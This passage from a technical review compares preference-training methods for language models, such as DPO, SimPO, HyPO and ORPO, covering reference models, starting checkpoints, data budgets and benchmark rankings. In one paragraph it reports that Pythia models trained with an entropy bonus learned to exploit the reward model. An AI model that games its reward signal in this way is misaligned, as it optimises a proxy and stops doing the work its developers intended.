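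Updating the reference model during training is meant to restore a fading training signal. As DPO separates the two responses in a pair, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 towards zero. After a hard update, the policy and the reference are identical again, so every weight returns to 0.5. But no fixed model then limits how far training can go. If each round reached its ideal model before the next update, four rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce the same model as a single run with $\beta = 0.025$.

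Mistakes also accumulate in iterative DPO, where each round's model becomes the next reference model. Suppose mislabelled pairs make the learned reward of one response too high by 0.1 in each round. With $\beta = 0.1$, this error multiplies the response's odds by 2.7 after one round and by 55 after four. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) identifies this risk and argues that the errors can grow from round to round and make performance oscillate.

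Updating the reference model has nevertheless helped in experiments. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared TR-DPO with ordinary DPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, starting from a supervised and an instruct checkpoint of each. TR-DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in all four cases, by 1.4 to 7.5 points. The paper tried only two values of $\beta$ for each method, 0.01 and 0.1, so part of TR-DPO's lead may come from the looser constraint that updating creates.

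### Removing the reference model

SimPO's loss compares the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, with a margin $\gamma$ and no reference model. Meng and colleagues leave out the reference model for two reasons. Running a second model takes memory and computation, and generation depends on the trained model's own probabilities, whereas DPO trains the ratio of those probabilities to the reference model's. The first reason is weaker than it seems, because developers can compute a frozen reference model's log-probabilities once and store them.

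Dropping the reference model is mathematically the same as choosing a particular one. Imagine a model that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. It gives a response of $|y|$ tokens a log-probability of $-|y|\log V$. With this as the reference model, DPO's log-ratio divided by the response's length is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \log V$$

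The $\log V$ term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the loss. SimPO is therefore length-normalized DPO with a reference model that generates random tokens, plus the margin $\gamma$. CPO doesn't divide by length, so its preference term corresponds to a reference model that gives every complete response the same probability, whatever its length.

A uniform reference model also changes the meaning of the KL penalty. With $N$ possible responses, the divergence is $\log N - H(\pi_\theta)$, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the model being trained spreads its probability. Penalizing this divergence is the same as rewarding varied output, an objective known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and Cohan proved the equivalence for the loss without length normalization. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) connected it to SimPO in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*.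 They stress that SimPO's length normalization and margin don't follow from the derivation, and they describe $\gamma$ as a fixed substitute for the margin that a reference model would set separately for each pair.

A supervised checkpoint gives gibberish almost no probability, so under DPO's standard theory the ideal model almost never produces it. A uniform reference model doesn't rule out gibberish in this way, and preference pairs seldom contain any, so the loss rarely lowers its probability directly. SimPO's models stay fluent because they start from a supervised or instruct checkpoint and remain close to it. Meng and colleagues measured a low KL divergence from that checkpoint, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied preference data and the tendency of language models to retain what they learned earlier.

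Liu, Liu and Cohan compared DPO with the plain loss, which uses neither a reference model nor SimPO's additions, on the same Mistral checkpoint. The plain loss scored 12.84 with answers averaging 745 tokens, while DPO scored 16.25 with answers averaging 359. The plain loss still improved considerably on the starting score of 7.57, so *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) overstates the result when it cites this work as showing that the reference model is a necessary constraint.

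The constraint matters more when the model keeps generating new responses during training. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models on summarization with reinforcement learning, replacing the KL penalty with a length-normalized entropy bonus. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where training with the KL penalty was stable, models of all three sizes learned to exploit the reward model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still exploited it at a twentieth of that learning rate and never beat its supervised checkpoint. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a lower learning rate, but it improved just as much with the bonus set to zero. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that SimPO is stable mainly because it trains briefly on fixed data, and that the entropy term in its derivation contributes little.

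### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

Even a strong reference model often gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues measured $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama 3 8B: the pretrained base, a supervised checkpoint and a model trained with SimPO. The rejected response had the higher probability less often under stronger versions, but still in about 45% of pairs under the SimPO model.

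On such pairs, DPO can reduce the weight too early. In Yuan and colleagues' example, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −3, $\Delta_\theta$ is −1 and $\beta$ is 1. The trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, but the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.12 because $\Delta_\theta$ is 2 higher than $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Their method, HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative. The weight in the example becomes 0.73, and it stays above one half until the chosen response is more probable. On all other pairs, HyPO is identical to DPO.

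HyPO outscored DPO, SimPO and six other methods in all four main setups. When training started from the supervised Llama checkpoint, its length-controlled win rate was 34.7, compared with 24.3 for DPO and 30.7 for SimPO. But the full recipe also used a SimPO-trained reference model and a fixed margin of 10. Removing both additions lowered scores by an average of 4.2 points across the Llama results, out of a total lead over DPO of 8.9. The change to negative offsets therefore accounts for a little over half of the improvement.

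Some of the disagreement that HyPO corrects may come from length. Yuan and colleagues use total log-probabilities, which are lower for longer responses. In the egg pair, the reference model gives the 20-token chosen response −44 and the 10-token rejected one −30, so HyPO would count this as disagreement. Per token, the chosen response scores higher, at −2.2 against −3.0. Setting the offset to zero would raise the pair's weight from 0.38 to 0.71 at $\beta = 0.1$ and push the model harder towards the longer answer. Consistent with this concern, HyPO trained from Mistral's instruct checkpoint beat DPO by 16.5 points on the raw win rate but only 3.8 on the length-controlled one.

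In other cases the reference model may be right and the label wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO could amplify label noise. Such noise may be common in public datasets, judging by Djuhera and colleagues' check with a separate reward model.

HyPO and *Pre-DPO* treat pairs that conflict with the reference model in opposite ways. *Pre-DPO* gives them less weight, on the theory that they are too hard to learn from, while HyPO gives them more. Both still beat ordinary DPO, possibly because both keep the training signal strong for longer. For any given model, HyPO never gives a pair less weight than DPO does, and *Pre-DPO* reports higher average weights than DPO at the end of training. A smaller $\beta$ has a similar effect, because weights then fall more slowly as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows.

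The search over $\beta$ therefore matters when judging any new treatment of the reference model. In a comparison with identical settings, the trained Llama model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in 60.4% of evaluation pairs with HyPO, up from 55.9% without it. Liu, Liu and Cohan raised the same kind of measure from 49.5% to 60.5% for a Mistral model by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, while keeping the ordinary DPO loss and the ordinary reference model.

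## Starting from a pretrained base or a supervised checkpoint

In ordinary DPO, the reference model is a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, so switching from a supervised checkpoint to a pretrained base changes the reference model too. A supervised checkpoint has also been trained on more data, already tends to answer prompts, and needs a lower learning rate. An experiment that compares the two starting points measures the combined effect of these differences unless its designers separate them.

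### What preference pairs leave out

Preference pairs show a model which of two answers is better, but they rarely show it that it should answer at all. Suppose a base model answers a prompt in 5% of its samples, half of them well and half badly, and otherwise produces some other continuation. A supervised checkpoint answers 99% of the time, again half well and half badly. Both train with DPO on pairs of a good and a bad answer until the odds of good against bad have risen 50-fold. If the good and bad answers receive equal and opposite adjustments, and nothing adjusts the other text, the results are:

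| | Good answers | Bad answers | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before DPO | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Base, after DPO | 15.6% | 0.3% | 84.0% |
| Supervised checkpoint, before DPO | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Supervised checkpoint, after DPO | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

The DPO loss is the same for both trained models, yet one is useful and the other still rambles most of the time.

A real network shares parameters between responses, so training on the pairs may teach it, to some extent, to answer questions. But the gradient only weakly reinforces this behavior. At the start of training, DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight, so the effects on features they share, such as addressing the question and then stopping, largely cancel.

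Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked the probability of the rejected responses, which the model never trained on. Both kinds became more probable. The researchers present this as a weakness of supervised training, which only raises the probability of its target responses and doesn't penalize the style to avoid. The result also shows that supervised training teaches what good and bad answers have in common, which a pretrained base model has yet to learn.

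Teaching a pretrained base to answer takes a larger change to the model than refining the answers of a supervised checkpoint. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the best learning rate from the pretrained base was $10^{-5}$. When they used only ORPO's preference term and started from a supervised checkpoint, the best rate was $5\times10^{-7}$, a twentieth as large. A run that starts from a base with a learning rate suited to a supervised checkpoint may stay close to the base.

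### Mistral from three starting points

In 2024, Saeidi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with four methods, each from three starting points: Zephyr's supervised checkpoint, the pretrained base it was trained from, and a later instruct checkpoint from Mistral. The table gives the resulting models' MT-Bench scores, out of 10.

| Method | Supervised checkpoint | Pretrained base | Instruct checkpoint |
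|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.75 | 4.92 | 7.51 |
| IPO | 6.18 | 3.11 | 7.60 |
| KTO | 6.65 | 6.10 | 7.51 |
| CPO | 6.40 | 6.06 | 7.08 |

Without supervised training, DPO lost 1.83 points and IPO lost 3.07, while KTO and CPO lost only 0.55 and 0.34. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO and CPO don't require a supervised stage. CPO's small drop makes sense because its loss includes a term for imitating the chosen response, which provides some supervised training. KTO has no such term, and the experiment doesn't show why its drop was also small.

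The starting point also affects how much the choice of method matters. The best and worst methods differ by 3.0 points when training starts from the base, but by less than 0.6 when it starts from either of the other two checkpoints. IPO comes last in the first two columns and first in the third. Saeidi and colleagues name KTO the best method in all three settings, but on MT-Bench it leads only when training starts from the base. MT-Bench has 80 questions, so gaps of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence of how the methods rank.

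Two confounds make it hard to attribute the losses to the missing supervised stage alone. The supervised checkpoint had already trained on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues that the base never saw, so the first column reflects more data as well as an extra stage. Every run also used a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for one epoch. Gorbatovski and colleagues found this rate best for ORPO's preference term after supervised training, but the rates that worked for them from a base were far higher. DPO and IPO might have lost less with a higher rate.

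Skipping the supervised stage usually raised scores on academic benchmarks. Each cell gives the score after starting from the supervised checkpoint, then the score after starting from the base.

| Method | GSM8K (mathematics) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.6 / 36.0 | 44.8 / 51.2 | 59.9 / 63.1 |
| IPO | 31.3 / 19.9 | 41.4 / 52.3 | 59.9 / 62.4 |
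| KTO | 34.7 / 42.2 | 45.9 / 53.0 | 59.5 / 62.3 |
| CPO | 27.9 / 34.2 | 45.1 / 50.0 | 59.1 / 62.6 |

Starting from the base model gives the better result in 11 of the 12 comparisons. These benchmarks depend much less on the habit of answering than MT-Bench, which gives the model no solved examples or ready-made answers. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts contained five solved examples, which show the model what format to use. TruthfulQA is scored on the probabilities the model gives to ready-made answers, so the model doesn't have to write one.

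Training on UltraChat may also have reduced the model's ability, since the supervised checkpoint scored only 26.8 on GSM8K before any preference training. The tables have no row for the untouched base. Some of the advantage of the runs started from the base may be ability that Mistral gained in pretraining and kept through a short run at a low learning rate.

### One dataset for both stages

Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the extra data from the comparison by using UltraFeedback for both stages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B first to imitate the chosen responses and then on the pairs. This tests one-stage methods such as ORPO directly, because the one-stage and two-stage versions learn from the same text.

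ORPO's loss uses an average probability per token, $p = \exp\big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$. With $p_w$ for the chosen response and $p_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w \;-\; \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

The first term is the imitation loss, and the second is the preference term, weighted by $\lambda$. In the egg example, the average log-probabilities per token were −2.0 and −3.1, so $p_w$ is 0.135 and $p_l$ is 0.045. The odds are 0.157 and 0.047, a ratio of 3.3. The imitation term is 2.0, and the preference term is 0.264 before weighting. With the $\lambda$ of 0.1 that Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, imitation makes up nearly 99% of the loss.

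The experiment also included ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), a one-stage method that scores each response separately. The one-stage runs from the base model could take two passes through the data, to match one supervised pass followed by one preference pass. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Starting checkpoint | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
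|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Imitation only (the supervised stage) | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO, full loss | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Base | ASFT, full loss | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| Supervised | ORPO, full loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Supervised | ASFT, full loss | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Supervised | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Supervised | ASFT, preference term only | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| Supervised | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

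Splitting ORPO into two stages raised its score by 9.3 points, from well below DPO's to about the same level. ORPO's 0.7-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 is smaller than the standard error of either score, and DPO is ahead on Arena-Hard. The supervised start alone can't explain the gain, because the full ORPO loss did slightly worse from the supervised checkpoint than from the base. The score rose only when Gorbatovski and colleagues also removed the imitation term.

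A wider search might improve the one-stage result and narrow the nine-point gap, although that gap is large for tuning to close. The best learning rate from the base, $10^{-5}$, and the best $\lambda$, 1.0, were both the highest values tried. The full loss after supervised training also did best at the highest learning rate tried for it.

### Why the imitation term becomes redundant

Gorbatovski and colleagues justify removing the imitation term by expanding the preference term. Since $\sigma(\log a - \log b) = \frac{a}{a+b}$, the preference term before weighting equals

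$$-\log p_w \;-\; \log(1-p_l) \;+\; \log\!\big[p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big]$$

ORPO's preference term begins with $-\log p_w$, which is the imitation loss, so the full ORPO loss includes that loss twice. The first two parts of the term alone make up ASFT's preference term.

The third part also depends on $p_w$, however, and it partly offsets the first. The derivative shows what remains. The imitation term pulls $\log p_w$ upward with a constant weight of 1, while the preference term pulls it with weight

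$$\frac{p_l}{p_w(1-p_l)+p_l(1-p_w)}$$

For the egg pair, this is 0.27, and the preference term pushes $\log p_l$ down with weight 0.24. If both probabilities are 0.1, as they might be under a base model, both weights are 0.56. The preference term then has the same limitation as DPO, because its pushes cancel on whatever the two responses share. A base model therefore still needs the imitation term to learn how to answer.

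After a supervised stage, the model has already learned what it can from the imitation term, and keeping the term does harm. As the model separates a pair, $p_l$ shrinks relative to $p_w$ and the preference term affects training less, but the imitation term keeps pushing the model towards the average chosen response at full strength. A model trained only to imitate those responses scored 6.7. This would explain why training from the supervised checkpoint gave 13.4 with the full loss and 24.1 with the preference term alone.

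ORPO's gradient divides each response's contribution by $1-p$, which amplifies it more when the probability $p$ is high. The factor is 1.1 at $p=0.1$ and 10 at $p=0.9$. Hong and colleagues have this reversed when they explain ORPO's fast learning by saying that the division amplifies the gradient at low probability. When ORPO adapts rapidly from a base model, the imitation term and the higher learning rate are probably the reason.

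### How much supervised data is enough

A small supervised stage may be enough if its main job is to teach a model to answer. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven supervised checkpoints on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, or 2,079 to 207,865 dialogues. They then ran eight preference losses on UltraFeedback from each checkpoint and from the pretrained base model. With about 10% of UltraChat, every method reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 score it achieved with the full set. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the dataset is needed, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 dialogues.

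Below 5%, the methods' results diverged, and DPO and IPO did best. At 3%, ASFT came next, ahead of ORPO, SimPO and the other methods that score each response separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that DPO and IPO both use a reference model, but three of the methods that did worse also use one.

A simpler explanation is that the methods used different learning rates. Each method kept the settings that had worked best when training started from the fully supervised checkpoint. The learning rates were $10^{-6}$ for DPO and IPO, $7\times10^{-7}$ for ASFT, $6\times10^{-7}$ for SimPO, $5\times10^{-7}$ for ORPO, and $3\times10^{-7}$ for the remaining three. The reported order at 3% matches the order of these rates. A model with little supervised training needs to change more, and the methods with higher rates could change it more in one epoch. If this is the reason, the low-data results show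 how each method's settings transfer and provide little evidence about the losses themselves.

The reused settings also make the base look worse than it should. In the earlier experiment, tuned runs from the base needed learning rates between $6\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. The result at 10% is more reliable, because that checkpoint almost reached its full score, so the settings chosen for the full checkpoint evidently suit it too.

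### Splitting a fixed budget

Supervised examples and preference pairs both cost money, so a developer may have to choose between them. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fixed the total number of examples at values from 100 to 20,000 and varied the supervised share from none to all in steps of a quarter. They trained separate models for summarization, helpful dialogue, following precise instructions, and grade-school mathematics. The study's more than 1,000 training runs started from pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. DPO was the main preference method, with KTO as a check.

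With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only supervised data worked best. As the number of examples grew beyond that, a larger share of preference pairs worked better. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them supervised did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters supervised. Preference data kept its advantage until no supervised data remained, and then performance dropped.

The best way to split a budget between supervised and preference data also depends on their prices. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the mathematics data, a supervised example cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. Published estimates for human work put the ratio of supervised to preference costs between 2:1 and 1:1. The researchers simulated ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 and found that spending most of the budget on supervised data was best only when the budget was small or when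 writing an answer cost much less than comparing two.

They call the drop at zero supervised data a cold-start problem. Running DPO directly on the smaller base models brought little or no improvement on any task. The 8B Llama model eventually improved at summarization and instruction-following given enough pairs, but only modestly at mathematics. Replacing 10% of a 10,000-pair budget with supervised examples largely fixed the cold-start problem. They report gains of 15% to 20% on benchmarks such as GSM8K from a supervised share below 10%. The pattern was similar with KTO. Improvement on instruction-following was more gradual.

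The mathematics task required numbered steps followed by the final number on its own line. The base model often gave a bare answer even when its instructions described this layout. One test question asks for the price of a pair of boots, given that two pairs of heels cost $33 and twice $33, and that together they cost $5 less than the boots. The correct answer is $104. The four models responded as follows:

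| Training of the Llama base model | Response to the boots question | Average response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working | 289 |
| 10,000 preference pairs | Numbered lines that repeat the same wrong statement | 568 |
| 1,000 supervised examples | Correct layout, but subtracts $5 and gets $94 | 426 |
| 1,000 supervised examples, then 9,000 pairs | Correct layout, $104 | 446 |

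The training responses averaged 457 characters. DPO from the base had taught the model to write more and number its lines, but not to solve the problem or stop. The length figures come from 50 test questions. Raghavendra and colleagues also read 50 responses by hand and found the same pattern, with some multi-step reasoning but little use of the required format.

They suggest that step-by-step answers are too far from the base model's usual behaviour, so DPO's constraint towards its reference model penalizes them. If this were the main cause, loosening the constraint by lowering $\beta$ should help a lot, but it improved mathematics performance only slightly.

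The source of the pairs may matter more. A Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint already trained on 1,000 supervised mathematics solutions wrote both responses in every pair. It had learned the numbered layout, so many rejected responses probably used it too, and DPO would have had little signal to favour that layout. The pairs were also close to on-policy for the run with 1,000 supervised examples, but far from the base model's own writing. The supervised examples also had the advantage of using questions from GSM8K's training set, while the pairs used questions from another source. The cold start is real in this setup, but it might have been smaller if the base model had written the pairs, or if only the chosen response in each pair had the right layout.

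These findings seem to contradict those of Saeidi and colleagues, whose DPO model did better on GSM8K without supervised training, but the two setups differed. Saeidi and colleagues put five solved problems in the prompt, which showed the base model the answer format, and their supervised data was general dialogue. Raghavendra and colleagues gave no solved examples, and their supervised data consisted of worked solutions in the required format. Supervised training helped most when it taught a format that the prompt didn't show.

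### Where to start a one-stage method

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, compared DPO and ORPO on six models, with and without an epoch of supervised training on the task's data. Their own method, COALA, leaves the language model frozen and trains a small network on top of it to steer which words it picks. They found that DPO needed the supervised start and, without it, often failed to beat supervised training alone on a large model. ORPO was the least sensitive to the starting point. They describe both findings but give no scores for the runs that skipped supervised training. One of the six models, Dolphin, had already been instruction-tuned, so skipping the supervised stage did not always mean starting from a pretrained base.

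A method can score about the same from a pretrained base and a supervised checkpoint either because it works well without supervised training or because it gains little from it. Feng and Pilanci's published scores fit the second explanation. From supervised checkpoints, DPO beat ORPO in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, by 1.6 to 16.8 points on their version of AlpacaEval 2. The ORPO loss they list includes the imitation term. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results with that term also fit the second explanation, with ORPO scoring 14.8 from the base and 13.4 from the supervised checkpoint.

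The reason to judge a one-stage method from the base model is that its designers proposed using it that way. It should then be compared with a complete two-stage recipe that uses the same data and the same amount of tuning. Hong and colleagues report a comparison of this kind for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter base model, which scored 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO and 0.78% with supervised training followed by DPO. But the supervised checkpoint scored only 0.11%, so the two-stage recipe had gone wrong before DPO began. With a working supervised stage, Gorbatovski and colleagues found the two-stage recipe ahead by 8.6 points.

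Dropping the separate supervised stage also appears to save only a modest amount of computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and Pilanci found that ORPO used about 20% more computation than DPO alone, and only 6% less than supervised training and DPO combined. ORPO is still appealing for a team that wants to manage one training run and one set of settings.

Starting from a supervised checkpoint isolates the preference term, because every loss is then applied to a model that can already answer. It also matches the situation of many developers, who already have such a checkpoint or can make an adequate one from a few thousand examples. But the test is fair to ORPO only if its imitation term is removed.

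Running the full one-stage loss from a supervised checkpoint answers neither question, because it saves no stage and trains the model a second time to imitate the chosen responses. For both ORPO and ASFT, it gave the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score of the three arrangements. A table that lists "ORPO" without naming the starting checkpoint and the terms in the loss could refer to any of the three arrangements, and their scores ranged from 13.4 to 24.1 on one model and one dataset.

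## How the setup changes the ranking of DPO variants

Much of the published evidence on DPO variants comes from two setups in the 2024 SimPO paper. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with nine methods in both a "Base" and an "Instruct" setup, and encouraged other researchers to adopt both setups. The models are now old, but later papers have kept reusing the setups and the released checkpoints. The methods rank differently in the two setups, which differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

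### What "Base" and "Instruct" mean

Preference training starts from a fine-tuned model in both setups, even the one called Base. In the earlier Mistral example, Lab A used the Instruct setup and Lab B used the Base setup. ORPO also starts from a fine-tuned checkpoint here, with its imitation term still in the loss, so its scores don't measure the one-stage recipe its designers proposed.

| | Base | Instruct |
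|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Supervised checkpoint trained on UltraChat | Released instruct checkpoint |
| Who wrote the responses | UltraFeedback's pool of models | The starting checkpoint |
| Who labelled them | GPT-4 | PairRM |
| Rejected response | Random choice from the three that were not chosen | Worst of five |

Moving from Base to Instruct changes the checkpoint, the source of the responses, the labeller and the rule for picking the rejected response all at once. The results for Llama 3 8B are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

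| | Base: score | Base: gain | Instruct: score | Instruct: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.2 | – | 26.0 | – |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 18.7 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 12.0 | 40.3 | 14.3 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 8.2 | 35.6 | 9.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 8.0 | 33.1 | 7.1 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 6.0 | 28.5 | 2.5 |

DPO's final score is 22.1 points higher in Instruct than in Base, but the Instruct model already scored 19.8 points higher before preference training, so the gain from DPO itself rose by only 2.3 points. ORPO's final score more than doubled from Base to Instruct, even though its gain was less than half as large. Final scores show which finished model is better, but gains are a closer measure of what preference training added.

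Comparing gains is also a problem, because a point of win rate is harder to gain at some levels than at others. DPO gained more points in Instruct than in Base, but it multiplied the starting model's odds of winning by only 1.9 in Instruct, compared with 3.4 in Base. Similarly, SimPO's lead over DPO grows from 3.8 points in Base to 4.4 in Instruct, but its odds of winning fall from 1.27 times DPO's to 1.20 times. Whether the choice of loss matters more in Instruct or in Base therefore depends on whether the difference is measured in points or in odds.

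### CPO's rise on Arena-Hard

SimPO ranks first on the length-controlled measure in all four combinations of model and setup. The order changes much more on Arena-Hard, as the Mistral 7B results show. Ranks are out of nine methods, which also include R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) and two older ranking losses, RRHF and SLiC-HF.

| | Base: win rate | Base: rank | Instruct: win rate | Instruct: rank |
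|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.3 | – | 12.6 | – |
| SimPO | 16.6 | 1 | 21.0 | 2 |
| DPO | 10.4 | 2 | 16.3 | 7 |
| IPO | 7.5 | 4 | 16.2 | 8 |
| ORPO | 7.0 | 6 | 20.8 | 3 |
| CPO | 6.9 | 7 | 22.6 | 1 |
| KTO | 5.6 | 9 | 17.9 | 6 |

CPO moves from seventh in Base to first in Instruct, while DPO falls from second to seventh. A more detailed table in the same paper swaps the Base scores of CPO and RRHF, giving CPO 5.8 and RRHF 6.9, which would put CPO eighth. The tables also differ in which Llama Base scores belong to CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF. In Instruct, CPO's lead over SimPO is within the margin of error, but its lead over DPO is not, since the 95% confidence intervals are 20.8 to 25.0 for CPO and 15.2 to 18.0 for DPO.

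Meng and colleagues point out that CPO's answers are about 50% longer than SimPO's and that Arena-Hard has no length penalty. The AlpacaEval 2 results for the same Mistral Instruct models support the idea that length helps CPO, which ranks second on raw win rate (28.8) but eighth on length-controlled win rate (23.8). But length can't explain CPO's rise from seventh place in Base, because its Arena-Hard answers were just as long there, averaging 823 against 812 in Instruct. IPO's answers were the second longest in Instruct, but it came eighth. Length probably helps CPO against its rivals within the Instruct setup, and something else about that setup made its long answers more likely to win.

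One possible explanation is the imitation term in the CPO, ORPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF losses. On Mistral, these four methods ranked fifth to eighth in Base but took four of the top five places in Instruct. Imitating the best of a model's own answers might do less damage than imitating answers from a mixed pool. The Llama results are evidence against a general rule, because the same change of setup didn't help these methods there. They ranked fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth on Arena-Hard in Instruct.

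### The same setups with other tests

In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues followed the four setups but scored the models on six tests of instruction-following, reasoning and knowledge. SimPO did not have the highest average in any setup. On Mistral, ORPO ranked first of nine methods in Base, where it averaged 31.6 to DPO's 26.8, but last in Instruct, where it averaged 32.6. Over half of ORPO's lead over DPO in Base came from IFEval, where ORPO scored 28.4 and DPO 11.1. In Mistral Instruct, no method matched the starting checkpoint's average of 34.9, so the ranking mostly reflects how much each method damaged the model.

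In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated new answers from the models released with the SimPO paper and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO in both Base setups, by 9.4 to 6.8 on Llama and 5.1 to 4.3 on Mistral, while SimPO stayed ahead on Llama Instruct, by 24.7 to 19.5. With win rates this low and only 805 questions, the Mistral Base result is a tie and the Llama Base gap is weak evidence. Still, the models were trained exactly as they were for the original table, so SimPO's consistent first place there depended partly on the evaluation.

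### An experiment that would separate the changes

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the conditions that might matter. If the checkpoint, the response writer and the labeller each have two options, there are eight combinations, and the SimPO paper's Base and Instruct setups cover two of them. The last column shows SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama.

| Starting checkpoint | Author of the responses | Labeller | SimPO's lead |
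|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Model pool | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Supervised | Model pool | PairRM | Missing |
| Supervised | Starting checkpoint | GPT-4 | Missing |
| Supervised | Starting checkpoint | PairRM | Missing |
| Instruct | Model pool | GPT-4 | Missing |
| Instruct | Model pool | PairRM | Missing |
| Instruct | Starting checkpoint | GPT-4 | Missing |
| Instruct | Starting checkpoint | PairRM | 4.4 |

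The lead differs by only 0.6 points between the two known rows. The changes may each matter little, or they may have larger effects that largely cancel out. For example, the instruct checkpoint could raise the lead by 4 points, the model's own responses could lower it by 5, and PairRM could raise it by 1.6. Two rows are not enough to distinguish these cases.

With all eight rows, one can estimate each effect separately. If $D(c,a,\ell)$ is the lead with checkpoint $c$, author $a$ and labeller $\ell$, the average effect of the checkpoint on the lead is

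$$E_{\text{checkpoint}} = \frac14\sum_{a,\ell}\big[D(\text{instruct},a,\ell)-D(\text{supervised},a,\ell)\big]$$

Each of the four differences is between two runs that differ only in the checkpoint. If the differences vary a lot, the effect of the checkpoint depends on the data, and the separate values are more useful than their average. Every run also helps measure the effects of author and labeller.

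The two starting checkpoints generate different responses, and the instruct model's are probably better. The design should therefore train each checkpoint on both sets of responses, to separate the benefit of on-policy responses from the benefit of good ones. This would bring the total to 12 combinations. The number of candidate responses per prompt and the rule for choosing the rejected one should be the same in all of them.

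Comparing two losses takes a manageable amount of training. Eight combinations need 16 trained models, or 48 with three training seeds (random numbers that set details such as the order of the data), plus tuning runs. All nine methods would need 216 models with three seeds. The standard error of an AlpacaEval score at this level is about 1.3 points, so the standard error is about 1.8 for each lead and about 1.3 for an effect averaged over eight leads. The smallest shift in SimPO's lead that the experiment could detect is therefore roughly 2.6 points, or somewhat more once differences between seeds are included.

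### Studies that ran part of it

Meng and colleagues tested one more combination, which kept the Llama instruct checkpoint and its own responses but replaced PairRM with the stronger ArmoRM. The scores are again length-controlled win rates.

| | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | +9.0 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | +7.9 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | +11.2 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | +1.0 |
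| CPO | 28.9 | 34.1 | +5.2 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | +9.6 |

Changing the labeller alone raised DPO's score by 7.9 points, more than the 4.4 points that separated DPO from SimPO. It also moved ORPO from eighth to fifth and KTO from fifth to a tie for seventh. SimPO's change is harder to attribute to the labeller than the other methods' changes, because its $\beta$ also went from 2.5 to 10 and its $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3.

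The paper concludes that a strong checkpoint and good data reduce the differences between algorithms. This holds for DPO and SimPO on raw win rate, where both scored 47.5, and for the top four methods on Arena-Hard. But the range of length-controlled scores across all nine methods grew slightly, from 17.8 to 19.8 points, so better labels brought a few good methods closer together but did not help the weak ones catch up.

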